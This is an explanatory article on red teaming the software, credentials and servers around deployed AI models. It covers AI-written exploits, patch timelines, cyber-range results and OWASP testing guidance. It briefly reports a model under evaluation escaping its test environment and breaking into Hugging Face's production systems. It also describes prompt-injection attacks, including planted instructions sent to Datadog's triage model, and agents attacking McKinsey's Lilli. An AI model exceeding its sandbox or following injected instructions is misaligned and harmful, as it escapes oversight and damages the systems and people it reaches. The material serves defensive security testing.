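# Red teaming the infrastructure around AI models when attackers can generate exploits with AI

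## What an AI deployment consists of and how it is tested

A deployed language model runs alongside other software that receives the user's message, looks up documents, passes the model's requests to outside services and records what happened. The model, this software, and the credentials and network they depend on make up the deployment stack. Red teaming the stack means attacking it with the owner's permission to learn what a real intruder could reach and whether anyone would notice. Security teams have tested ordinary software this way for decades. The work has changed because companies have connected models to private records and to tools that can move money or send email, and because language models can now write working attack code, sometimes within hours of a flaw becoming public.

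### One request through the stack

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support assistant why a refund has not arrived. The message first reaches the front end, which consists of the web page or app and the interface (API) that connects it to the shop's servers. The front end should verify the customer's identity. An attacker might try to impersonate someone else here, or to find a server address that can be used without a login.

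The application then searches for relevant text, such as the refund policy and the customer's past orders, and adds it to the model's input, a step called retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Attackers have reason to steal the contents of the document store. They also have reason to add text to it, because models do not reliably distinguish documents from instructions. In an attack known as prompt injection, a sentence planted in a document can make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the shop's. The input also includes the system prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions to the model, and anyone who can edit it can change every answer the assistant gives.

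All this goes to a model gateway, a service that routes requests to one or more models and usually holds the access keys for them. A thief with those keys can run models at the shop's expense. An intruder who controls the gateway may also be able to read or alter customers' conversations, since they all pass through it. The gateway sends each request to an inference server, which loads the model onto processors and computes the answer. This server runs on expensive hardware and holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and, briefly, the text of customers' conversations. If the shop rents its model, the provider runs this server, and the shop usually doesn't have permission to test it.

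To check on the payment or resend it, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request that other software carries out, often over MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data). Attackers are interested in the credential the tool uses. A credential that can refund any order is far more useful to them than one that works only for the customer making the request. Finally, the stack writes logs, which often contain whole conversations, sometimes including passwords that people have pasted in. An intruder may want to read the logs or delete traces of a break-in from them.

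Real deployments arrange these steps differently, and a single weak point can expose several of them. In February 2026, the security firm CodeWall used an autonomous AI agent to attack Lilli, the internal assistant of the consultancy McKinsey. The agent found 22 API endpoints that required no login, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. It then used SQL injection, an old technique that makes a database run an attacker's text as a command. In under two hours, it had read and write access to 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million document fragments used for retrieval. The same database held 95 system prompts, so an intruder could have silently changed how Lilli worked for 43,000 users, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*.

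McKinsey said it fixed the problems within hours and that a forensic investigation found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, adds that CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs it used, so outsiders cannot check the full extent themselves.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody do what the system's owner meant to prevent. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw. At McKinsey, the missing login checks were vulnerabilities, and the text that CodeWall's agent sent to the database was an exploit.

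A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, who have had no days to fix it. An N-day is a flaw that is publicly known but not yet patched everywhere. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given system. For example, a researcher reported a flaw in the Chrome browser on 11 February 2026 and the fix came two days later, but attackers were exploiting it before then, according to Datadog Security Labs' *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up*. The flaw was a zero-day until the report, though many people use that term until a fix exists. It became an N-day on 13 February, and a computer whose owner installed the update on 20 February had a patch gap of seven days.

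A company can shorten its own patch gap but can do much less about zero-days, which AI agents now find too. Deutscher (2026), in *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents*, describes agents that discovered a zero-day in RubyGems, a service that hosts code libraries, and tried at least six times to exploit it, though it is unclear whether they succeeded.

### Four kinds of test

People use "red teaming" loosely for several activities that answer different questions.

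| Test | Aim | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Match software versions and settings against known flaws | A list of possible flaws, usually ranked by severity | Zero-days, most flaws in the company's own code, and whether an attacker could reach a listed flaw |
| Penetration test | Find exploitable flaws within an agreed set of systems | Confirmed flaws, with evidence and suggested fixes | Systems outside the agreement, and whether defenders would notice an attack |
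| Red team exercise | Reach a goal, such as customer records, while defenders go about their work | An account of the route taken and of what the defenders saw and did | Flaws that lie off that route |
| Test of model behaviour | Find inputs that make the model produce forbidden output or actions | Prompts, with how often each one worked | The software around the model |

If the shop's gateway runs an outdated component, a scan would list it among perhaps hundreds of other entries. A penetration tester would show that the flaw exposes the gateway's keys. A red team would take the keys, try to reach the refund system from there, and see whether anybody raised an alarm. The US standards body NIST describes this last activity in its catalogue of security controls, where it calls for exercises that "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational information systems". Someone testing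 the model's behaviour could send it thousands of prompts without ever coming across the component.

Scan results call for particular caution because a matching version number does not prove that a flaw is present. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source tool that scans AI infrastructure and tests agents and models. It sorts its infrastructure findings into verified, version-based and inferred, and readers of any scan report would benefit from asking for the same breakdown.

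### Two meanings of "LLM-generated attack"

An attacker can use a language model to write exploit code that targets software, or prompts that target another model. These two kinds of attack require different skills and remedies, and different people usually test for them.

Attacks on software already run with little human help. The Hacker News reports that a financially motivated attacker used a group of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the loop that usually produces machine-written prompts: an attack model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge model decides whether the answer counts as a failure. Criminals are also building tools for indirect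 prompt injection, in which hostile text reaches an AI agent through material it reads (Underhill, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2026). What follows is mainly about exploit code aimed at software, and it covers prompts where they help an attacker get into or out of that software.

One attacker can target both conventional software and an AI model, as the monitoring company Datadog found on 27 February 2026. *When an AI agent came knocking*, the company's own description of the incident by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, identifies the attacker as a GitHub account that described itself as an autonomous agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker first proposed a code change that injected a command into an automated build workflow. The command failed on the first try but ran on the second, 18 minutes later, which let the attacker push a harmless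 change to a side branch. About two hours after its first attempt, the attacker filed two bug reports containing instructions for the Claude model that sorts Datadog's incoming reports. Among other things, the instructions told the model to relabel every open issue. The model flagged the text as an attack and did not comply.

Datadog's permissions kept the successful half of the attack away from the main code and important secrets. Other projects fared worse. The same account gained the ability to run code in five of the seven repositories it targeted, according to InfoQ (2026). The failure of the other half is less reassuring than it looks, because the attacker made only two attempts. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6, a later model. If the prompts had worked, the attack would have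 spread back into the software through the model's tools. At McKinsey, the path ran in the opposite direction, from a database flaw to the model's instructions.

### From testing models to testing systems

The "red" in red team comes from a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from there through American Cold War simulations to the National Security Agency, which began using red teams in the 1980s to assess classified computer systems. In each case, the team played an opponent who would use any method that worked.

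After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, "red teaming" came to refer mainly to testing a model's behaviour. A US executive order of 2023, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined AI red teaming as an organised search for "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". That definition is broad enough to include a server, but the examples given with it were harmful or discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour and misuse. Convenience probably helped narrow the meaning too. Anybody with an account can prompt a model, whereas attacking the machines behind it requires the owner's consent, and a developer about to release a model wants to know how it behaves before any particular deployment exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes red teaming largely as a search for inputs that cause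 harmful behaviour.

Publications on AI red teaming and cybersecurity red teaming show how far the two fields had drifted apart. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier literature review to compare 99 AI papers with 69 cybersecurity papers. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none reported scanning or exploiting the ordinary software around it. None of the cybersecurity papers described exploiting an AI component. Such a complete split is unlikely to be due to chance, although papers are an imperfect guide to what testers do for paying clients.

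Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from this work, two of which concern the software and infrastructure around the model. The first is that attackers tend to prefer simple methods and to combine weaknesses in different parts of a system. A test of the model alone may therefore find problems that do not carry over to the product, and will miss others in the product's filters, databases and cloud resources. The second is that models add new security risks to the existing ones.

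One of the products processed video with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used media component. An attacker could use a crafted video file to make the server send requests to internal systems. Prompting the model would not have revealed this flaw. The engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network. In another operation, the testers used prompts in less common languages to learn about the application's internal functions, got the model to write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private user data. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite outside research on encrypted chatbot traffic, which showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct answers from the lengths of the text fragments in transit. The fix was to change how the data was sent, because the model was working as intended.

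These are the team's own recollections of its work, and they are nearly two years old. They don't include a count of how often each type of weakness turned up, and four of the five detailed case studies concern a model's output. The paper is good evidence that ordinary software flaws occur in AI products and can be serious, but a company can't use it to decide how to divide a testing budget.

Others have since called for "system-level" testing, though they do not all mean the same thing. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, written for the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model from a product (the application around it) and from a system (the product in its deployment, with its monitoring, staff and users). They argue that a safe model can become dangerous once it can run code or make payments, so testers should also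 probe interfaces, retrieval and plug-ins. But most of their system-level proposals concern spotting and banning malicious users, and they say little about servers and credentials. Majumdar and colleagues propose a much broader scope. Their "macro-level" red teaming covers seven stages in a system's life, from deciding whether to use AI at all to disposing of the system's data, alongside "micro-level" tests of the model. Microsoft defines the system as the end-to-end application, including whatever hosts the model, which is the most practical of the three definitions for somebody planning an attack on a deployment stack.

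*AI Red Teaming*, a 2024 post by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argues that testing AI is a branch of testing software, which engineers have practised systematically for more than four decades. It says the supposed differences between the two also exist in conventional software. Software faults in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths in the 1980s, and braking software in cars has to cope with unexpected situations. Conventional programs can also be unpredictable because of race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which operations happen to run and can be very hard to reproduce. If this is right, a company that sets up a separate process for testing AI is duplicating work.

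Lilli fits their argument well. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, called its flaws "Classic AppSec [application security] failures that just happened to reach an AI system".

The argument is weaker on what happens after a test. A programmer can often fix a software vulnerability with a small change to the code, but many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues point out. They disagree with people who conclude from this that AI needs its own institutions for reporting flaws. They argue that attackers take the easiest path regardless of field, and that security engineers have dealt with unfixable flaws before, such as Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors. Engineers responded to Spectre by blocking the known exploits, making new ones harder to develop and limiting what a successful attacker could reach.

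Spring and Bawa are largely right about gateways, databases and inference servers, where established methods apply. For prompt injection, however, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model that reads untrusted text can produce any output and may reveal any private information in its input. A tester who accepts this can spend less time proving that the model will fail and more time testing what the surrounding software allows when it does.

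## How quickly AI models turn a flaw into a working exploit

Attackers can find the flaw a security patch fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program and working out what mistake the changed code corrects. This technique, called patch diffing, used to take specialists weeks, which gave everybody else time to install the fix. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited. Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google, analysed 25 N-days in 2020 and found that 16 took a month or more to exploit.

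*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and reports that Anthropic's models did the same work in hours. If that holds outside the laboratory, a company can't count on a few weeks without attacks after each patch, and a test that leaves out newly disclosed flaws will be too easy.

### From a patch to an exploit

Half of the study used 18 security fixes to SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model worked in an isolated Linux environment with a command line and a text editor but no internet access. It received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and two builds of the engine, one with the fix and one without. The researchers withheld the advisory, the original bug report and Mozilla's test for the fix.

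The models first had to make the engine crash. The researchers accepted a submission only if it crashed the unpatched build but not the patched one, which confirmed that the model had hit the right flaw. Six models each had three attempts per flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, succeeded on 14 of the 18 flaws. Its first crash took about 12 minutes, and 13 of the 14 took less than 40. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 11 and the older Opus 4.5 on two. In a separate run of 50 attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, and Opus 4.8 on one.

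A crash shows that an attacker can reach the flaw, but an exploit has to use it to do something the attacker wants. The researchers put a random secret in a file that JavaScript inside the engine can't normally open. An exploit counted if it read the secret on the unpatched build and failed on the patched one. Starting from crashes the models had already produced, Mythos Preview wrote eight working exploits. The fastest took just under an hour, including the time to find the crash, and the slowest took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the other models wrote none.

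Mozilla's fixes appear in its public source code before they reach users. The median delay for these patches was 19 days, and the delay for the flaw that Mythos Preview exploited first was 18 days. An attacker watching the source code could have had a working exploit for nearly all of those 18 days, while users had no update to install.

The other half of the study covered 21 flaws in the kernel, or core, of Microsoft Windows, each of which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models received the compiled files from before and after the patch, a partial reconstruction of the source, a comparison of the two versions, public debugging information and Microsoft's advisory. The flaws dated from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The researchers tested each result by recompiling the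 model's code, running it from an unprivileged account on a fresh virtual machine, and checking whether the account had gained SYSTEM privileges, which give full control. A language model also reviewed each exploit for cheating, such as replacing the command that reports the current user.

Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. It turned eight into full privilege escalations for $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. No other model completed a full escalation. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 13 of them and took full control through one rated "unlikely". Companies that use these ratings to decide which patches can wait have reason to reconsider.

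These exploits would not be enough for a complete attack. The Firefox tests used a standalone build of the engine, and in the full browser an attacker would usually need another flaw to escape the browser's restrictions on web pages. The Windows exploits require the attacker to already have an account on the machine. The researchers also turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so an ordinary customer would have found the work harder. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a real campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, none of which they tested.

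The timings also somewhat understate how long an attacker would need. They record the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, and each flaw was timed separately, so an attacker would need to run many attempts in parallel to get all eight Firefox exploits in 12 hours. The Windows times leave out about two hours of preparatory analysis. More than half the patches in each set yielded no exploit, and specialists built the test environment, so the results don't support Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that a lone operator without specialist skills can turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. But the checks on each exploit were strict, and an attacker may need only one that works.

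### Why exploit writing suits language models

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, published by security researcher Sean Heelan in January 2026, describes an earlier, smaller experiment. Heelan gave agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a compact JavaScript interpreter. Another of his agents had found the flaw, so there were no published exploits to copy. The agents had to exploit it in six scenarios with different protections and goals, such as opening a command line or connecting back to an attacker's server. They wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

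Most of the solutions took less than an hour. Heelan allowed each run 30 million tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for), and a run of that size cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write a file even though Heelan had removed the interpreter's file functions and switched on several modern defences against memory attacks. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours for about $50, or about $150 counting the other agents running in parallel.

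Heelan attributes this success to an agent's ability to work on an exploit offline and check the result automatically. The agent can fail thousands of times on a private copy of the software without the victim knowing, so the attacker can buy more attempts instead of hiring more experts. Heelan cautions that the experiment provides less information about later steps, such as moving through the victim's network, where one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation.

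QuickJS is also at least ten times smaller and simpler than the engines in Chrome and Firefox. The agents got round its defences through known gaps, as human exploit writers usually do. Five months later, the Anthropic study removed some of the doubt raised by QuickJS's small size.

Newer models have done better. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint report by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, found that the best models could use 20 of the 41 flaws, on average, to run code of their choice. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then achieved a perfect score and found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks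 Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

On a version of the benchmark rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, the same model scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. This lower score is probably a better estimate of how the model would do on a newly disclosed flaw, because it may have seen discussions of older flaws in training. It's hard to tell from the score how many exploits the model finished, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% on the original version in July without completing any.

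OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model can qualify by developing zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The security firm Irregular also tested the model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Few deployment stacks are fully hardened, so this result offers their operators limited reassurance.

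### Tests of complete intrusions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies the later steps of an attack with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In one range, The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to a network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The Decoder reported that a newer version of the model also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. By July the two most reliable public models finished The Last Ones in six and seven of ten attempts.

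The Last Ones is an easy target in some respects. AISI planted a route through it, nobody defends it, and an attacker faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) says this range has stronger security controls and no planted route.

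GPT-6.2 Astra nevertheless solved it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median time and cost as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

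Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. No security team was watching either. The lack of a security team matters most for Heelan's argument, because a model that can make mistakes without consequence is still doing something like an offline search. Zero Energy shows that a model can plan and persist through a well-built network. A red team exercise can add the defenders that the range leaves out.

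### How fast real attackers move

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents and retrieval systems by arranging blocks on a screen. On the evening of 17 March 2026, an advisory disclosed a critical flaw in it. A feature for publicly shared workflows accepted code from anyone, without a login, and ran it on the server. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that within hours the security company had set up honeypots, decoy systems that ran vulnerable copies of Langflow and recorded attacks on them.

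The first attempt came about 20 hours after the advisory. Sysdig found no public exploit code on GitHub at that point and concluded the attackers had worked from the advisory, which identified the vulnerable feature and explained how the code got in. Identical probes came from four internet addresses, probably all used by one operator running a popular open-source scanner. Other attackers followed with their own scripts, looked through the server's files and tried to install more malware.

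About 25 hours after the advisory, one attacker began collecting credentials. The attacker copied the server's environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and searched for databases and configuration files. On a typical Langflow server, these would contain database logins, cloud credentials and keys for AI providers, so stealing them could give an attacker access to much more than Langflow. Organisations take a median of about 20 days to install patches, according to Sysdig.

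A honeypot records only the attacks that reach it, so the first exploitation elsewhere may have come sooner. The case is also a poor measure of AI's speed, because Sysdig presents no evidence that a model wrote the exploit. A competent person could have written it in an evening, since the attack needed a single web request and the advisory explained the mechanism.

Broader statistics also show exploitation speeding up, but they measure different things. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell to an estimated minus seven days in 2025. Mandiant counts from the day the maker releases a patch, so a flaw that attackers exploited before then, as a zero-day, has a negative time. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

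The negative mean can't establish Kutscher's reading that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists, though they may well do so. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws 2, 3, 4 and 6 days after their patches, and a fifth 50 days before its patch. The mean is minus seven days, although four of the five attacks came after the patch. A company that wants to know how quickly it must install updates needs the distribution of times for flaws exploited after their patches, which the mean doesn't show.

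Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures how long the US agency CISA takes to add a flaw to its public list of exploited vulnerabilities. That time depends partly on how quickly somebody notices the attacks and how quickly the agency responds. The Langflow flaw was still not on the list when Sysdig published its account, two days after the advisory.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
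|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | From release of a patch to first exploitation | Mean of −7 days in 2025 |
| Zero Day Clock, quoted by Sysdig | From disclosure of a flaw to first exploitation | Median of 771 days in 2018 and of hours in 2024 |
| Rapid7 | Time until CISA lists a flaw as exploited | Median down from 8.5 to 5 days, mean down from 61 to 28.5 |
| Xiao and colleagues | From a model's receipt of a patch to a working exploit in the laboratory | Just under an hour for the fastest Firefox exploit |

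The way time to exploit is measured can change the figure more than several years of real change do. For 2018, the Zero Day Clock's median is twelve times Mandiant's mean. Anyone who quotes a time to exploit in a test plan should say which events start and end the measurement, and which flaws it covers.

### Whether AI is the cause

Most of the measured acceleration came too early for the models in these experiments to have caused it. The Zero Day Clock's median had already fallen to hours by 2024. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches "were the direct result of AI", and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Spies' growing use of zero-days against network equipment also lowers Mandiant's mean, whether or not AI writes the exploits.

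Evidence that AI plays a part is stronger for 2026. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, which Google says it "may have prevented". Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July a model under test discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There is less doubt about AI's role in that case, but it began as an evaluation, not a criminal attack.

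The most prominent attack from autumn 2026 that may have involved an AI-written exploit hit the European Commission, disrupting payroll and other staff systems for more than ten days. The Commission detected it on 22 October and confirmed in November that the attackers had used AI. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) adds that Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, an open-source framework that uses commercial models to find and exploit vulnerabilities, though the Commission didn't name it. Neither the Commission nor the press has reported that a model wrote a new exploit for the attack. ARTEX could equally have found a known weakness and used existing code.

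The NCSC's experience makes that second possibility quite plausible. The agency reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both can be true if attackers have mostly used AI to carry out familiar attacks faster.

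Investigators will probably still struggle to tell who or what wrote an exploit, because the finished exploit may carry no trace of its author. They may need the attacker's prompts or the model provider's records to be sure. Public evidence therefore doesn't reliably link any large incident of autumn 2026 to an AI-written exploit, but it can't rule one out.

### The attacker a test should assume

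A company can plan a test without settling that question. It needs to know what an attacker could do, and laboratory results are more useful for this than the history of past breaches. For any serious flaw in software that outsiders can reach, testers should assume that an exploit may exist on the day the fix becomes public. Many patches won't yield one so quickly, but nobody can reliably identify those in advance, as the Microsoft ratings showed. For an N-day, testers need only assume that the attacker has a budget of a few thousand dollars. For a zero-day, they can skip the search and start from the access the flaw would have given them.

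Safeguards limit who can use the strongest models in this way. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get round them, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When UK AISI and CAISI tested one of these, Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. It finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview first did so. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and that the gap has since narrowed, though it warned that open-weight models might not repeat the latest jumps in capability. A test planned for next year should therefore allow for an attacker whose model has roughly this year's best capabilities and no safeguards.

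Stealth has improved much less than speed. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's network attack and exploitation tasks but 52% on its evasion tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. The NCSC also finds today's attack frameworks noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may not be. A traditional red team that moves quietly through a network for weeks won't show whether staff can handle an intruder who sets off dozens of alarms and reaches its goal before anyone has read them. The FBI has seen attackers using ARTEX go from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, so at least part of the exercise should run at that pace, including at night.

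## What published guidance says a test should cover

At least half a dozen public documents describe how to test an AI system, and following most of them is voluntary. All of them recommend testing more than the model, but they differ on how much of the surrounding software to include, and some leave most of it to other documents. A company that orders a test "according to OWASP" could therefore get either an attempted break-in or a list of test prompts.

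The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit foundation that publishes free advice on software security. Its documents have no legal force, but auditors and large customers treat them as a baseline, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from Respan, which sells AI testing software.

### From the model to the running system

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides a test into four phases. In the model phase, testers look for biased or harmful output, ways around the model's safety training, and tampering with the model or its training data. In the implementation phase, they try to bypass the guardrails around the model and poison the documents it retrieves. In the system phase, they test infrastructure, including the components that host the model, store its data and connect it to other software. In the runtime phase, they examine the system in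 use, for instance whether staff trust the assistant too readily or whether one agent can mislead another.

The system phase matters most for a deployment stack. Its checklist includes trying to run commands through the model's output, escape from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code), and get past firewalls and API gateways. Testers also look for tampered software packages and check whether an attacker could run up the owner's bill.

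OWASP describes the guide as an introductory primer and its contents as a list of techniques, so a team would need to add a lot before using it. The checklists set no priorities. For example, the system checklist includes both a machine's power consumption, which can leak information, and its authentication, which usually matters far more. Login checks appear in three of the four phases, so a company that pays for only one phase may not know how thoroughly it has tested its logins. None of the checklists mentions SQL injection, which CodeWall's agent used to get into McKinsey's database, although the guide includes it elsewhere as a goal for testing systems in use.

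The guide is also unclear about whether a test should cover detection and response. Its chapter on scope makes them optional, but the system checklist includes alerts and incident response. A test without these is closer to a penetration test than to a red team exercise, so the contract should specify whether they are included.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which came out on 20 October, divides up the work instead of the system. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described its eight phases in July, when OWASP released a draft for comment:

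1. **Planning.** The team sets objectives, finds people with the right skills and agrees the rules of engagement.
2. **Reconnaissance.** Testers gather information about the target's design and defences. The way a system refuses an unsafe request, for example, may reveal which family of models it uses.
3. **Attack surface mapping.** They chart every point where somebody could reach or influence the system, and match known threats to this map to produce a test plan.
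4. **Exploitation.** They attack, using prompt injection, poisoned training data or documents, attempts to copy the model, and instructions hidden in images, audio or generated code.
5. **Persistence.** They check whether a compromise can outlast a single chat, for instance by corrupting an agent's memory, and whether they can push the system into actions it should not take.
6. **Impact assessment.** They work out what data the attack exposed and how far the damage could spread, and rate its severity on a consistent scale.
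7. **Reporting.** They score the attacks in a way that others can reproduce, with measures such as the attack success rate.
8. **Remediation.** The team writes a detection rule for each confirmed exploit and adds the attack to the automated tests that run when developers change the software.

The remediation phase is a valuable addition because any attack that worked is then repeated against every new version of the system. The exploitation phase is narrower than its name suggests, since all the attacks NeuralTrust lists target the model or the material it reads and produces. OWASP's summary of the manual mentions models, applications, multimodal interfaces and agents, but not infrastructure. Most of the eight phases resemble the stages of an ordinary red team exercise, so a team could easily use them to attack an outdated gateway, but a buyer who wants that should ask for it in writing.

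### The layers of agents and retrieval systems

The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project, is more precise about which parts of a system to attack. Its *AI security testing* divides penetration tests of agents into four layers and tests of retrieval systems into five.

| System | Layer | What testers attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reasoning | The model's goals and instructions |
| Agent | Tool execution | The checks on which tools the agent can use, and with what values |
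| Agent | Infrastructure | The API gateway, credentials, keys and logs |
| Agent | Communication between agents | Messages between agents and the way agents prove their identity |
| Retrieval | Ingestion | Connections to document sources and the software that opens incoming files |
| Retrieval | Indexing | The process that splits, stores and removes documents |
| Retrieval | Retrieval | The rules on which users can see which documents |
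| Retrieval | Prompt assembly | The separation between retrieved text and trusted instructions |
| Retrieval | Output | The answer, which may leak data or contain unsafe links or code |

A single attack can involve items from both lists. Suppose the shop's assistant uses product reviews to answer questions, and an attacker posts a review containing hidden instructions to issue a refund. The ingestion layer accepts the review, the indexing layer stores it, and the retrieval layer selects it for another customer's question. The application then puts it next to the shop's own instructions. If the model follows the hidden instructions, the checks in the tool execution layer determine whether the refund is issued. A tester who sees only that no refund was issued won't know which layer stopped the attack. The model may have ignored the hidden instructions, in which case the refund checks remain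 untested.

The infrastructure layer gets less detail than the others. It includes checking whether an agent under attack can suppress or alter its logs, which few conventional checklists would mention, but it doesn't name the inference server or its surrounding network.

The Exchange's most useful rule may be that the report must list whatever the testers did not reach, because "coverage gaps are findings". Before starting, the testers and the client agree on minimum coverage, which means the layers to test, the depth of the tests and the number of test inputs. An ordinary report lists only flaws, so a component that nobody examined looks the same as one that passed. Under the Exchange's rule, if the shop's model provider refuses permission to test its inference server, the refusal appears among the findings, and somebody at the shop has to accept the risk or ask for the provider's own test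 results.

The rule works only if both sides agree on the list in advance. Testers can always think of something else they didn't try, and a list written after the test makes it tempting to leave out an awkward gap.

The Exchange's general section leaves out conventional penetration testing, saying that many other resources cover it. The introduction names such testing as one of three strategies for an AI system, so the Exchange isn't presenting the section as complete. But a buyer who copied only that section into a contract would get tests for prompt injection, leaked data and unsafe output. Those tests could miss problems that attackers can exploit without fooling a model, such as the missing login checks at McKinsey, the outdated media component in Microsoft's video product and the Langflow flaw that let strangers run code on a server.

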